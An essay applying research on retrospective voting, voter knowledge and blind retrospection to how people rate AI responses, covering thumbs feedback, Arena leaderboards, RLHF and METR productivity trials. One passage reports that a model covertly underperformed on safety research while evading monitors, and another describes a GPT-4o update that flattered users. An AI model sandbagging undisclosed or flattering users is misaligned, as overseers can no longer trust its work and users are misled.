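# What research on voter competence and retrospective voting implies for human judgments of AI

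## How voters judge governments and how people judge AI

Retrospective voting means voting to keep or replace incumbents based on how things went while they were in office. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, largely because it offers a way for voters to judge governments even though most voters know little about policy. A voter who can't explain what a central bank does may still know whether work is easier to find than it was four years ago.

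People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude are in a similar position. Few know how the system works, and many could not have written its answers themselves, yet companies collect millions of their judgments and use them to choose and train models. Here, a rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI output is recorded, whether an ordinary user or a paid annotator. Research on voters is older and much larger than research on raters, so it is a sensible place to look for mistakes both groups might make and for things both might do better than their critics expect.

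### Voting on the record

The modern argument begins with *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), the last book by the American political scientist V. O. Key. Surveys of the 1940s and 1950s had suggested that voters inherited their party and had only a hazy idea of what it intended. Key reexamined the polling data and separated "standpatters", who stayed with their party from one election to the next, from "switchers", who changed parties. According to Econlib (2010), he accepted that many citizens vote a party line, but thought switchers were more numerous than his colleagues realized and ultimately decided elections. The Washington Examiner's *VOTERS AREN’T STUPID*, a popular defence of the ordinary voter, repeats his finding that switchers mostly moved in line with their own views.

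Key himself addressed the objection that switchers might be following a personality. He accepted that personality mattered to a degree, but used Franklin Roosevelt's career to argue that it did not matter much. A harder objection to answer is that some switchers may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's opinions. A poll that records a person's opinions and vote together cannot show which came first.

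Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) developed Key's insight into a fuller theory. Fiorina argued that citizens need not know what policies a government pursued, because they live with the results. According to the Washington Examiner, pundits and activists compare the candidates' plans, while average citizens vote for or against the incumbent (the person or party now in office) based on how things have gone. Fiorina also treated party loyalty as a running tally of past verdicts, so even a voter who sticks with one party may be judging its record over a longer period.

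Voting is harder than this makes it sound. In *Quality Control*, a short book of experiments on the subject, Hart and Matthews divide the voter's task in two. Voters must first integrate a stream of information, such as months of grocery prices and news stories about them, into one impression of how things went. Then they must appraise that impression, which means deciding whether it counts as good or bad. Voters can fail at the second step even when they have only one fact to appraise. A Canadian with a cough who waits a week to see the family doctor cannot tell from the wait alone whether the health system is doing well or badly, because that depends on what wait was reasonable to expect.

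Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish incumbents for hardship whether or not the incumbents caused it, a claim known as blind retrospection.

Voters can keep or replace an incumbent for two purposes, selection and sanctioning. Selection means using the record to judge who is more competent and so will do better next time. Sanctioning means using the prospect of reward or punishment to change how officeholders behave. Hart and Matthews associate sanctioning with Key, and selection with later work on economic voting by Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson.

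Selection and sanctioning can call for different votes. Suppose a mayor let the roads decay for three years, but learned from it and is now the ablest candidate. A voter focused on selection would keep the mayor, while one focused on sanctioning would remove the mayor to deter the next one from neglecting the roads. But by election day, punishment can't undo the neglect, so a voter who looks only ahead will forgive the mayor, and a mayor who expects to be forgiven has less reason to maintain the roads.

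Both purposes involve accountability, which Fearon (2012) defines by two conditions in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*. One party is accountable to another if there is an understanding that it must act on the other's behalf, and if the other can reward or sanction it for how it does so. Employees are accountable to employers in this sense, and elected politicians to voters. An AI assistant fits the definition only loosely. It is supposed to act for the user, but the user who rates a response has no power over the model, because the company that runs it decides whether the rating counts and how much.

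### Collecting judgments of AI

The simplest method is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Users click them only when they choose to, and each click records approval or disapproval of that one response without comparing it to another. Companies use this feedback to monitor a model and sometimes to train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. Before a launch, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and examines their thumbs feedback, their choices between responses shown side by side, and their patterns of use. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it also trained the model on thumbs data, and the resulting model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

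Paid annotators judge more deliberately. In a pairwise comparison, they see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The form of the question can vary widely, as Lambert shows in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one response. Other interfaces allow a tie. Almost every developer then reduces the answer to one chosen response and one rejected response.

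Lambert puts a typical contract for this work at about $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. Lambert also describes pages of instructions on how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which outsiders almost never see. Some paid raters are experts. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that the company Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade what models produce. These experts are not much like poorly informed voters, at least while they stay within their own field.

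The public leaderboard is the method that looks most like an election, and the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, the visitor votes, and the site then reveals their names. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, and anyone may vote as often as they like, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. There is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also offers a mode with no voting.

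People consult the ranking to see which model is best, which is a form of selection. But the votes also reach developers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores privately, and receive conversation data for improving their models. A politician would be in a comparable position if they could test five versions of a manifesto on real voters and publish only the winner.

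### From a choice to a trained model

Preference-based training means training a model to produce responses that people, or a second model standing in for them, rate highly. Its best-known form is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline it runs like this:

1. Developers train a base model to predict text, using a very large body of writing.
2. They train it further on examples of good responses, written by people or by existing models.
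3. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompts and choose the better of each pair.
4. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how raters would judge it.
5. The assistant writes responses to many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

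No one has to look at the responses in the final step. The reward model extrapolates from the raters' past choices to cases they never saw, and it can reproduce any habits reflected in those choices.

Turning choices into numbers takes a formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score r. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

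P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of raters will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Training compares this prediction with raters' actual choices. Each choice of A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, the predicted probability of B. Each choice of B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, these adjustments cancel out.

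So the score registers how often people chose a response, and nothing about why. A rater who checked the facts and one who liked the layout push it equally far. The formula also assumes that a single scale exists. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit them. Lambert argues that real preferences break nearly all the conditions that would justify one number: they drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and mix tone, length, honesty and taste. (How to combine the judgments of people who disagree is the subject of social choice theory.)

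Arena uses the same formula to rank whole models on a scale like that of chess ratings. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and Kimi K3 twelfth with 1489 for the week ending 6 September 2026. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, people would choose the first model over the twelfth about 53 times in 100.

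Human ratings still shape current models, though outsiders cannot tell how much. Developers now train heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code that must pass a test. According to Lambert, they use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. In 2025 OpenAI described using several reward signals, which covered whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them.

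The most recent disclosures come from summaries of training data that the companies published for the European market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and states that the company may train on chats that users submit with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. It does not specify whether people or AI models expressed the preferences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, work by experienced professionals, and text generated by earlier models, but does not mention ratings. Neither company gives the share of each kind of data. The safest reading is that human ratings are now one kind of training data among several, and that they probably matter most for advice, explanation and manner.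 In those areas nobody can mark the raters right or wrong, and the same is true of voters most of the time.

Leaderboards clearly serve selection. Preference-based training is the closest thing AI has to sanctioning, but it works differently. A politician reads the polls and decides to behave differently, whereas the training algorithm changes the model directly, whether or not anything in the model anticipates a reward. Sanctioning in the ordinary sense applies better to AI companies, which can lose customers.

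### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Voters and people who rate AI responses face the same basic task. They have limited expertise, and they must reduce many aspects of a past performance to one verdict. A voter who thinks the government did well on the economy but poorly on hospitals can't say so on a ballot, just as a user who finds a response clear but doubts its second paragraph can't express that with a thumbs-up.

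The differences are large, however, and they do not all point the same way. Voters judge a government every few years on thousands of decisions, while a user can rate twenty AI responses in an afternoon, each a few paragraphs long and still on the screen. The user has little to remember or add up, so rating should require little of what Hart and Matthews call integration. It requires more when the output is a long piece of work by an AI agent, or when the user is deciding whether to renew a subscription after six months of mixed results, which is probably the closest thing in AI to a retrospective vote.

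Raters who make pairwise comparisons can also see both candidates do the same job, whereas voters can't see how the opposition would have governed the same country over the same four years. Two models answering one prompt face the same difficulty, so a hard question does not by itself make one of them look bad. Thumbs feedback lacks this advantage, because a user who gives a thumbs-down may be reacting to a poor answer or to a question that had no good answer.

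People can switch AI assistants more easily than a country can change its government. An electorate can change its government only on certain dates, and the result binds those who voted against it. A dissatisfied user can open a rival assistant in another tab. Switching becomes harder once an assistant has stored months of personal context, or an employer has built its procedures around one supplier, but it remains far easier than changing a government. This should help users select better assistants, because they can try an alternative before committing to it.

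Key and Fiorina argue that voters can judge a government without knowing about policy because they have already seen its results, such as whether they found work. People who rate AI responses usually do so before seeing any results. Someone who asks an assistant about a clause in a lease rates the answer within seconds, but learns whether the advice was sound only when the landlord objects months later. The rating reflects how good the answer looked. Governments create the same difficulty with pensions or flood defences, whose results may come long after the next election, but for AI responses such a delay is close to the normal case. Code is the main exception, since it often runs or fails at once. The best defence of the uninformed voter therefore does not automatically apply to the uninformed rater, who may be judging expected results more than actual ones.

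### What one judgment is worth

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of why voters know so little. He argued that their ignorance is rational: people decline to learn about an issue when the cost of learning exceeds the expected benefit. Let p be the probability that one vote decides the election, B the value of the better result to the voter, and C the cost of finding out which result is better. Learning is worthwhile only if p × B is greater than C. If p is one in ten million and B is $10,000, p × B is a tenth of a cent, which is less than the cost of an evening spent reading party manifestos. People do follow politics out of interest or a sense of duty, but Downs argued that the hope of swaying the result gives them almost no reason to.

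Rating an AI model has the same structure. According to IT之家, Claude Fable 5's score in September 2026 rested on 27,189 votes and had a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points. Assuming evenly matched opponents, reversing one vote would have moved that score by about 0.03 points. One thumbs-up among millions in a training set presumably matters even less. A rater who wants better models in future therefore has almost nothing to gain from spending ten minutes checking a response before judging it.

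When people choose an assistant for themselves, p is 1, because the user who picks a model gets that model. Downs's reasoning predicts that the same person will take more care in this role, and more still when the stakes are high, as when a clinic chooses a tool to summarize patient records. But users may still choose without much care, because B may be small. When the leading models are only a few points apart, the gain from finding the best one may not justify an afternoon of testing, and choosing by price or habit is sensible.

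This contrast doesn't apply to paid annotators, who may lose work if they judge badly. They have an incentive to satisfy whoever checks their labels, which encourages accuracy only as far as the checker can recognize it.

Whether a finding about voters also applies to ratings of AI depends on three questions. Is the finding sound in politics, where some famous results have not held up when re-examined? Is the mechanism behind it present when people rate AI? Has anyone observed the effect in those ratings? No study appears to have tested the comparison as a whole, so answers to the last question have to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

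The evidence for rational ignorance is uneven. Decades of surveys confirm that voters know little about policy, but they do not prove Downs's explanation, that voters have little reason to learn because a single vote counts for so little. The same incentive is plainly present in leaderboard votes and thumbs feedback, and mostly absent when people choose for themselves. It remains an inference that raters take less care because of it.

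## Whether people can tell how well things went

Key and Fiorina's defense of the ordinary voter assumes that people at least know how their own lives have changed. Voters don't need to read manifestos, but if they think unemployment rose when it fell, they will punish the government for a failure that never happened. Ratings of AI assistants depend on the same assumption, because a person who says a tool helped is reporting a change they believe took place.

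### What voters know about the economy

The political scientists Timothy Hellwig and Dani Marinova tested the assumption in *More Misinformed than Myopic* (2014). "Myopic" refers to the common view that voters judge only the last year or so of a term. The 2012 US presidential election suited the test because economic trends differed depending on the period considered. Since Barack Obama took office in January 2009, growth had improved greatly and the budget deficit had widened. In the year before the election, growth was sluggish and the deficit was shrinking.

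In a March 2012 survey, 1,044 Americans were asked whether unemployment and economic growth had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They were randomly assigned to judge either the past year (539 people) or Obama's whole time in office (505 people). Hellwig and Marinova (2016) report in *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record* that 60% of those judging his whole time in office got the unemployment trend right, compared with 47% of those judging the past year. For growth, the figures were 28% and 41%. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

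Voters did not know much more about the past year than about the whole term, as they should have if they remembered only recent events. Whether they judged the economy over the past year or the whole term also made no consistent difference to how those judgments affected their votes.

Some correct answers may reflect mood more than knowledge. Unemployment in March 2012 was slightly higher than when Obama took office but lower than a year earlier. A respondent who knew nothing but felt that times were bad would have been right about unemployment over the whole term and wrong about the past year. On growth, the same respondent would have done better on the past year than on the whole term. The survey answers show this same pattern.

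"Misinformed" may also be too strong a word. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham 2023) found that even people who reported complete certainty in a falsehood gave unstable answers over time. Many of the people who were wrong about the deficit in 2012 may have had no belief about it before they took the survey.

Party loyalty also shapes the answers. In early February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, 18% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats rated the economy excellent or good, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). By mid-April the figures were 36% and 11%, though the share among all adults hardly moved, from 24% to 23%. Both parties were rating the same economy, so at least one party's answers mostly reflected something other than its condition. Events still affect the answers, though. Between January and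 July 2026 the Republican figure fell from 49% to 41%, while Americans' worry about gas prices rose sharply.

Consumer sentiment is now far lower than economic conditions would suggest. In *It's Not the Economy. It's Who's Running It*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) used past data to estimate what the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment should be, given unemployment and inflation. His estimate for the summer of 2026 was about 82. The actual figure was 52, roughly the same as in May 1980, when unemployment was about twice as high and inflation about four times as high.

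Wolfers suspects that falling confidence in the government has lowered sentiment. In late 2024, the share of people who thought the government was doing a poor job on economic policy exceeded the share who thought it was doing a good job by 14 percentage points. By May 2026, the difference was 66 points. Historically, each 10-point worsening goes with a fall of about 4.5 points in sentiment, so a 52-point worsening would go with a fall of about 23. Wolfers leaves open whether one causes the other, and causation could run either way, since people who feel poor may blame the government. Most of the index's questions also ask about the future, and people can be pessimistic about next year without misjudging this year.

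The New Republic's *It Was Never Just Vibes* challenges the habit of treating public gloom about the economy as an error. The challenge is fair when that gloom is compared with two statistics, since inflation measures how fast prices are rising, while shoppers also notice how high they already are. But some questions, such as whether the country is in a recession, have factual answers. Audacy's *57% of Americans think country is in a recession, but it's not* describes a Guardian poll from Trump's second term, taken when the economy was growing at its fastest pace in two years.

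People's reports about their own finances are much steadier than their ratings of the national economy. In an October 2025 survey, the Federal Reserve (2026) found that 73% of adults were doing at least okay financially, the same as a year earlier and five points below the 2021 peak. Only 26% rated the national economy good or excellent, down from 50% in 2019, as the journalist Dan Burns reports. This fits the idea that people know their own situation better than the country's, but both figures are self-reported. *Digging into the Pocketbook* matched an election survey with respondents' income records and found both partisan bias and real information in their views of the economy, though separating the two required the income records.

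### What developers believed about their own speed

For AI users, one study has made that kind of independent check. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, about two hours each, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their own hours and typically recorded their screens.

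The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The study had only 16 developers, so its estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if the true slowdown was 2%, developers who thought they had saved 20% of their time were off by 22 percentage points.

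These developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the hours they actually spent, so they had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the difference AI made. No developer can observe that difference directly, because someone who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it.

The screen recordings may help explain what went wrong. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort, which could have made it seem faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

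The trial covered experts working on code they knew well, where an AI assistant has least to add, and the tools it tested are now far out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was believable for early-2025 tools, but much less so for the models that followed. The participant had also withheld tasks from the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

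This became a serious problem when METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the newcomers. The intervals for the change in task time were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, so both include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that required working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants admitted withholding tasks they didn't want to do without it.

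If the 18% figure is right, the developers' 2025 belief has since become nearly true. That wouldn't show that they had become better judges, because the tools could have improved while their belief stayed the same.

Reported gains are now much larger. METR (2026) surveyed another group of 349 technical workers, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median claimed increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

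The 2025 trial directly observed the error in AI users' beliefs about their own productivity. We can only infer whether it carries over to ratings of AI. This seems most likely when a rating expresses general satisfaction with a tool, as in a decision to renew a subscription, and less likely when a rater compares two responses on the screen.

### More code than finished software

Developers who feel more productive with AI are doing more, but their releases increase much less than their activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project's code) by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number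 of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan, so each release took about twice as many commits as before. Across four app marketplaces, the study found moderately more new apps and no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula shows how severe the limit can be. Let A be the AI's contribution and H the human's, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

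Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output grows by about 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%, because someone still has to review the code, test it and decide to release it. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

A developer who judged AI by the amount of code it produced would greatly overrate its effect on finished software. Counts of commits and releases show that the amount of code, the most visible sign of progress, has become a poor guide to the final result, though they can't show how many developers are misled by it. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. These problems often fall to a colleague, or to the same developer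 months later, after the good impression has formed.

### What users can and cannot check

Code is easy to rate when it runs or crashes at once. How easy other results are to judge depends on the user as well as the task. A reader fluent in both languages can see whether a translation is faithful, but for someone who reads only one of them, the same translation is as hard to judge as a medical diagnosis.

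Medical and legal advice is hard for most users to check, partly because results take time and partly because the results may not show whether the advice was good. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not learn much from taking them, since a dangerous combination may do no harm the first time. Raters still have to give a verdict, and may judge by what they can see, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout.

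A hidden shortfall occurs when a system does worse work than it could have and the result doesn't show it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Voters have the same difficulty judging a trade treaty, because they can read the terms the government obtained but not the terms a better negotiator would have obtained.

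Raters cannot report a shortfall they cannot notice. A thumbs-up for an adequate answer looks the same in the data whether the model could have done no better or held back a much better answer. Pairwise comparison helps if one response happens to show that a better answer was possible, but not if both fall short in the same way. Training on such ratings can also make responses more convincing without making them more accurate.

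### Whether information helps

Where the missing facts exist, the obvious remedy is to supply them. Metaketa I, a coordinated set of field experiments, tried this with voters in developing countries. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports its six completed trials, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, and two in Uganda. A seventh, planned for India, was not completed.

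Less than two months before an election, randomly chosen voters privately received a flyer, text message or video about the incumbent's performance. The messages covered how actively legislators took part in parliament in Benin, the quality of public services in Burkina Faso, and the misuse of municipal money in Mexico. They were factual and nonpartisan, and they compared the incumbent with other politicians.

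In every trial except the Mexican one, researchers first asked voters what they believed about the politician's performance. The correlation between those beliefs and the measured record was 0.053, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so voters had plenty to learn. The researchers expected support for the incumbent to rise among voters whose politician had done better than they thought and to fall among those whose politician had done worse.

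Neither good news nor bad news had a statistically detectable effect on support for the incumbent. Across 24,007 observations, the estimated effect of good news was an increase of 0.62 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19). For bad news, it was an increase of 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). The experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about five points, so they could have missed a change of one or two.

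On average, the information didn't change what voters thought of politicians' integrity or effort, which seems to be why it had little effect on their votes. How well people understood the messages also varied widely between trials. Good news did increase support when three of the trials delivered it in public, but one study accounted for most of that effect.

Facts can change minds in other settings. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, asked Americans how much a 20% rise in income would add to their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 6.8 points. The researchers then told about half of them, chosen at random, that according to the scientific evidence the gain is about one point. Afterwards the informed group's average was 4.2 and the other group's was 7.0, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Informed people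 also became slightly less willing to choose a higher-paid job with longer hours.

Metaketa I gives AI companies a reason to test whether showing raters a measured accuracy score changes their ratings, rather than assume it will. It does not show that raters would ignore the score. A flyer about parliamentary attendance covers one small part of the case for or against a politician, and voters may have forgotten it by election day. A note that the second claim in a response is false bears directly on the rating, and the rater sees it while judging the response. Paid annotators may also be instructed to penalize errors, whereas voters are free to care about something else.

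In METR's survey of AI users, its own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more accurate, but they may equally have overcorrected, or do work in which AI helps less.

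## Blame and credit for events nobody in charge controlled

Voters who know exactly how the past four years went can still misjudge the government, because much of what happens to people does not depend on who is in office. Crops fail, storms cause floods, and foreign wars raise the price of oil. Achen and Bartels's theory of blind retrospection holds that voters do not separate such luck from the effects of what the incumbent did.

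Arguments about retrospective voting often combine three claims that need separate evidence: voters react to events outside the incumbent's control, reacting is irrational, and elections therefore fail to hold politicians accountable. Voters may have a good reason to react to a flood, for example, and even an irrational reaction may be too small to change who wins.

### The summer of 1916

Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, and Woodrow Wilson ran for reelection as president that November. No president can control sharks, so a drop in Wilson's vote near the attacks would suggest that voters punished him for bad luck.

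Achen and Bartels (2018) explain in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* why they thought the fatal shark attacks on the Jersey Shore were politically important. The deaths caused a sensation because most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked. Hotels and guest houses along much of the shore stood about 75% empty at the height of the season. President Wilson and prominent members of his administration were nearby, and people explicitly blamed him for not solving the problem.

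Achen and Bartels found that Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the four beach counties than in the rest of the state, after adjusting for his 1912 result in each county and for "machine counties". In the machine counties, local Democratic organizations that offered immigrants jobs and help in return for votes had turned against him. Within Ocean County, his vote fell by 12.8 points more in beach towns than in nearby mainland towns.

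Drought hurts far more people than sharks do. Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, and concluded that voters usually punish the incumbent party for them, though the size of the penalty varies considerably. In an early version of this work, they estimated that 2.8 million people, between 2% and 3% of those who voted, voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

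They found no such punishment after locust plagues or the influenza pandemic of 1918. They argue that politicians lose votes over suffering only when someone has presented it as a political problem. In their version of blind retrospection, voters who suffer hear an account of who is to blame and may accept it whether or not it is reasonable, rather than punishing politicians by reflex.

### Ninety-seven shark attacks

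In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016), Fowler and Hall matched all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 with county results in presidential elections. They tested whether the incumbent party did worse than usual in counties with an attack, compared with other counties in the same state and election.

The estimated loss was 0.5 percentage points, less than a sixth of the New Jersey figure. The standard error was 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.9 points to a gain of about 0.9. Fowler and Hall tried nine other versions of the analysis, such as counting the number of attacks or treating a state's whole coast as affected. One of the ten estimates, a loss of 0.7 points, was statistically significant. If sharks had no effect and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one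 significant result.

Their data included 11 cases in which, as in 1916, the attack came in an election year and the president was running again. The estimates for those cases pointed to a small gain for the president, but they were not significant either.

Fowler and Hall also reexamined New Jersey. Achen and Bartels had chosen which counties to count as affected, which to classify as having political machines, and which to leave out (they dropped Essex County). Fowler and Hall ran the analysis with all 396 combinations of choices they considered defensible. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91% of them and not statistically significant in 74%.

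The result for towns was more fragile. Achen and Bartels had omitted Seaside Park because they believed it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall found that it had not, and adding it back cut the estimated drop in Wilson's vote from 12.8 points to 5.6. When they accounted for other boundary changes and included all four beach counties, beach towns moved 0.4 points towards Wilson.

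In the most damaging test, Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections with no recent fatal shark attack. If the usual statistical test were reliable here, it should have found a "significant" difference by chance in about 30 of these elections. It found significant differences in 161 of them, or 27%. In 32% of these placebo tests, the difference in either direction was at least as large as in New Jersey.

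This happens because neighboring counties are not independent observations. They share industries, newspapers and kinds of voter, so they tend to swing together. If n observations have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5, four beach counties are worth 4/2.5, or 1.6. Achen and Bartels's test treated them as four, which made an ordinary coastal swing look like a rare event. Fowler and Hall estimate that a difference as large as New Jersey's would arise without any shark effect about one time in three, rather than the one time in a hundred that the original test implied.

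### Achen and Bartels's reply

Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general influence elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined a season's business and people blamed the president, and they suspected that few of the other 96 attacks had either effect. They added that the important quantity is the share of elections affected by irrelevant events, which could be large even if hardly any single type of event matters.

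Achen and Bartels also defended their choices about New Jersey. The 1912 vote was a poor baseline for Essex County because its Democratic boss was the only county leader to fight Wilson that year. Counting every coastal county as affected includes Hudson County, which had docks but no beach tourism to lose. Fowler and Hall's alternative list of machine counties described the 1960s. When Achen and Bartels ran other models that they thought fitted the history, the estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points. They argued that Fowler and Hall's revised data for Seaside Park were inaccurate because electoral procedures had changed since 1916, and that the effect returned once they corrected for this.

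Their answer to the placebo tests is weaker. They point out that everyone knows coastal and inland counties differ, and that Fowler and Hall never say what else could have changed the Jersey Shore's vote in 1916. In *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) correctly argues that this misunderstands the test. The placebo results show how often a gap between coastal and inland counties appears without shark attacks, which weakens the evidence even if nobody can name the cause. However, Fowler and Hall could not reproduce the adjustment for political machines in every state, so 27% may overstate the error rate of a more careful model.

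In the rest of their reply, Achen and Bartels defend the shark finding by narrowing it. Fowler and Hall respond, in a passage Gelman quotes, that Achen and Bartels now accept that voters did not blame incumbents for about 99% of recorded attacks. And if a case counts only when people lose income and blame the president, 1916 looks much like ordinary economic voting. Hotel owners had a terrible summer, and some voted against the party in power. That may well have been unfair to Wilson, but it is less surprising than the idea that shark attacks themselves turn people against presidents. The data are compatible with both a 3-point loss and no loss.

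### Football games

Shark attacks can ruin a hotel, but college football results have no comparable consequences, so an effect on elections would be much harder to excuse. According to the summary reprinted in *Effect of irrelevant events on voters* (2010), Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo found that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election for president, governor or senator gave the incumbent an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote. The effect was larger for teams with stronger fan support.

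Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes accepted that the design was sound, because the result of a game is close to random. But they suspected that the reported effect was due to chance, because the claim was surprising, the test had little power to detect a real effect, and a journal would probably not have published a finding of no effect. As a rough illustration, suppose one in twenty such ideas is true, a study detects a true effect 30% of the time, and a false positive occurs 5% of the time when there is no effect. Of 1,000 ideas, 15 would then produce correct positive results and about 48 would produce false ones, so only about a quarter of the positive results would be right.

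Researchers can't rerun fifty years of college football games to see whether they affected elections. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* (2015), Fowler and Montagnes instead tested predictions that should hold if the effect were real. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is running again. Professional football should also have a similar effect. None of these predictions held.

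One of the original researchers replied in *Are you ready for some smashmouth football* (2015) that the new tests changed the interpretation of the finding but did not replicate it, so they could not show it was a false positive. Some of the tests seemed to support the finding, since places near the home county also responded to wins and losses. The researcher also thought it odd to classify Texas as a minor football team.

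Malhotra and Mo then returned to the question with two other political scientists, Graham and Huber. In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* (2023), the four preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan before carrying it out, and added more recent elections. They did the same for Achen and Bartels's study of droughts and floods and for an earlier study of tornadoes. Each finding held up well in some respects and badly in others. In *A call for an open science approach to improve the transparency of observational research*, Graham and colleagues conclude that the evidence is weaker than first reported, but that they neither fully confirmed nor overturned any of the three studies.

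For football, the estimates shrank but mostly kept the same sign. The two teams disagree about what that means, because most of the data came from the original study. Fowler and Montagnes give the example of an imaginary experiment on 1,000 people, to which a second team adds 400 more. If the effect was 1.61 points in the first 1,000 people and exactly zero in the next 400, the combined estimate would still be 1.15, so a combined estimate with the same sign is weak support for the original finding. Fowler and Montagnes report that in the new data alone, most estimates had the opposite sign, and they could statistically reject an effect as large as the original.

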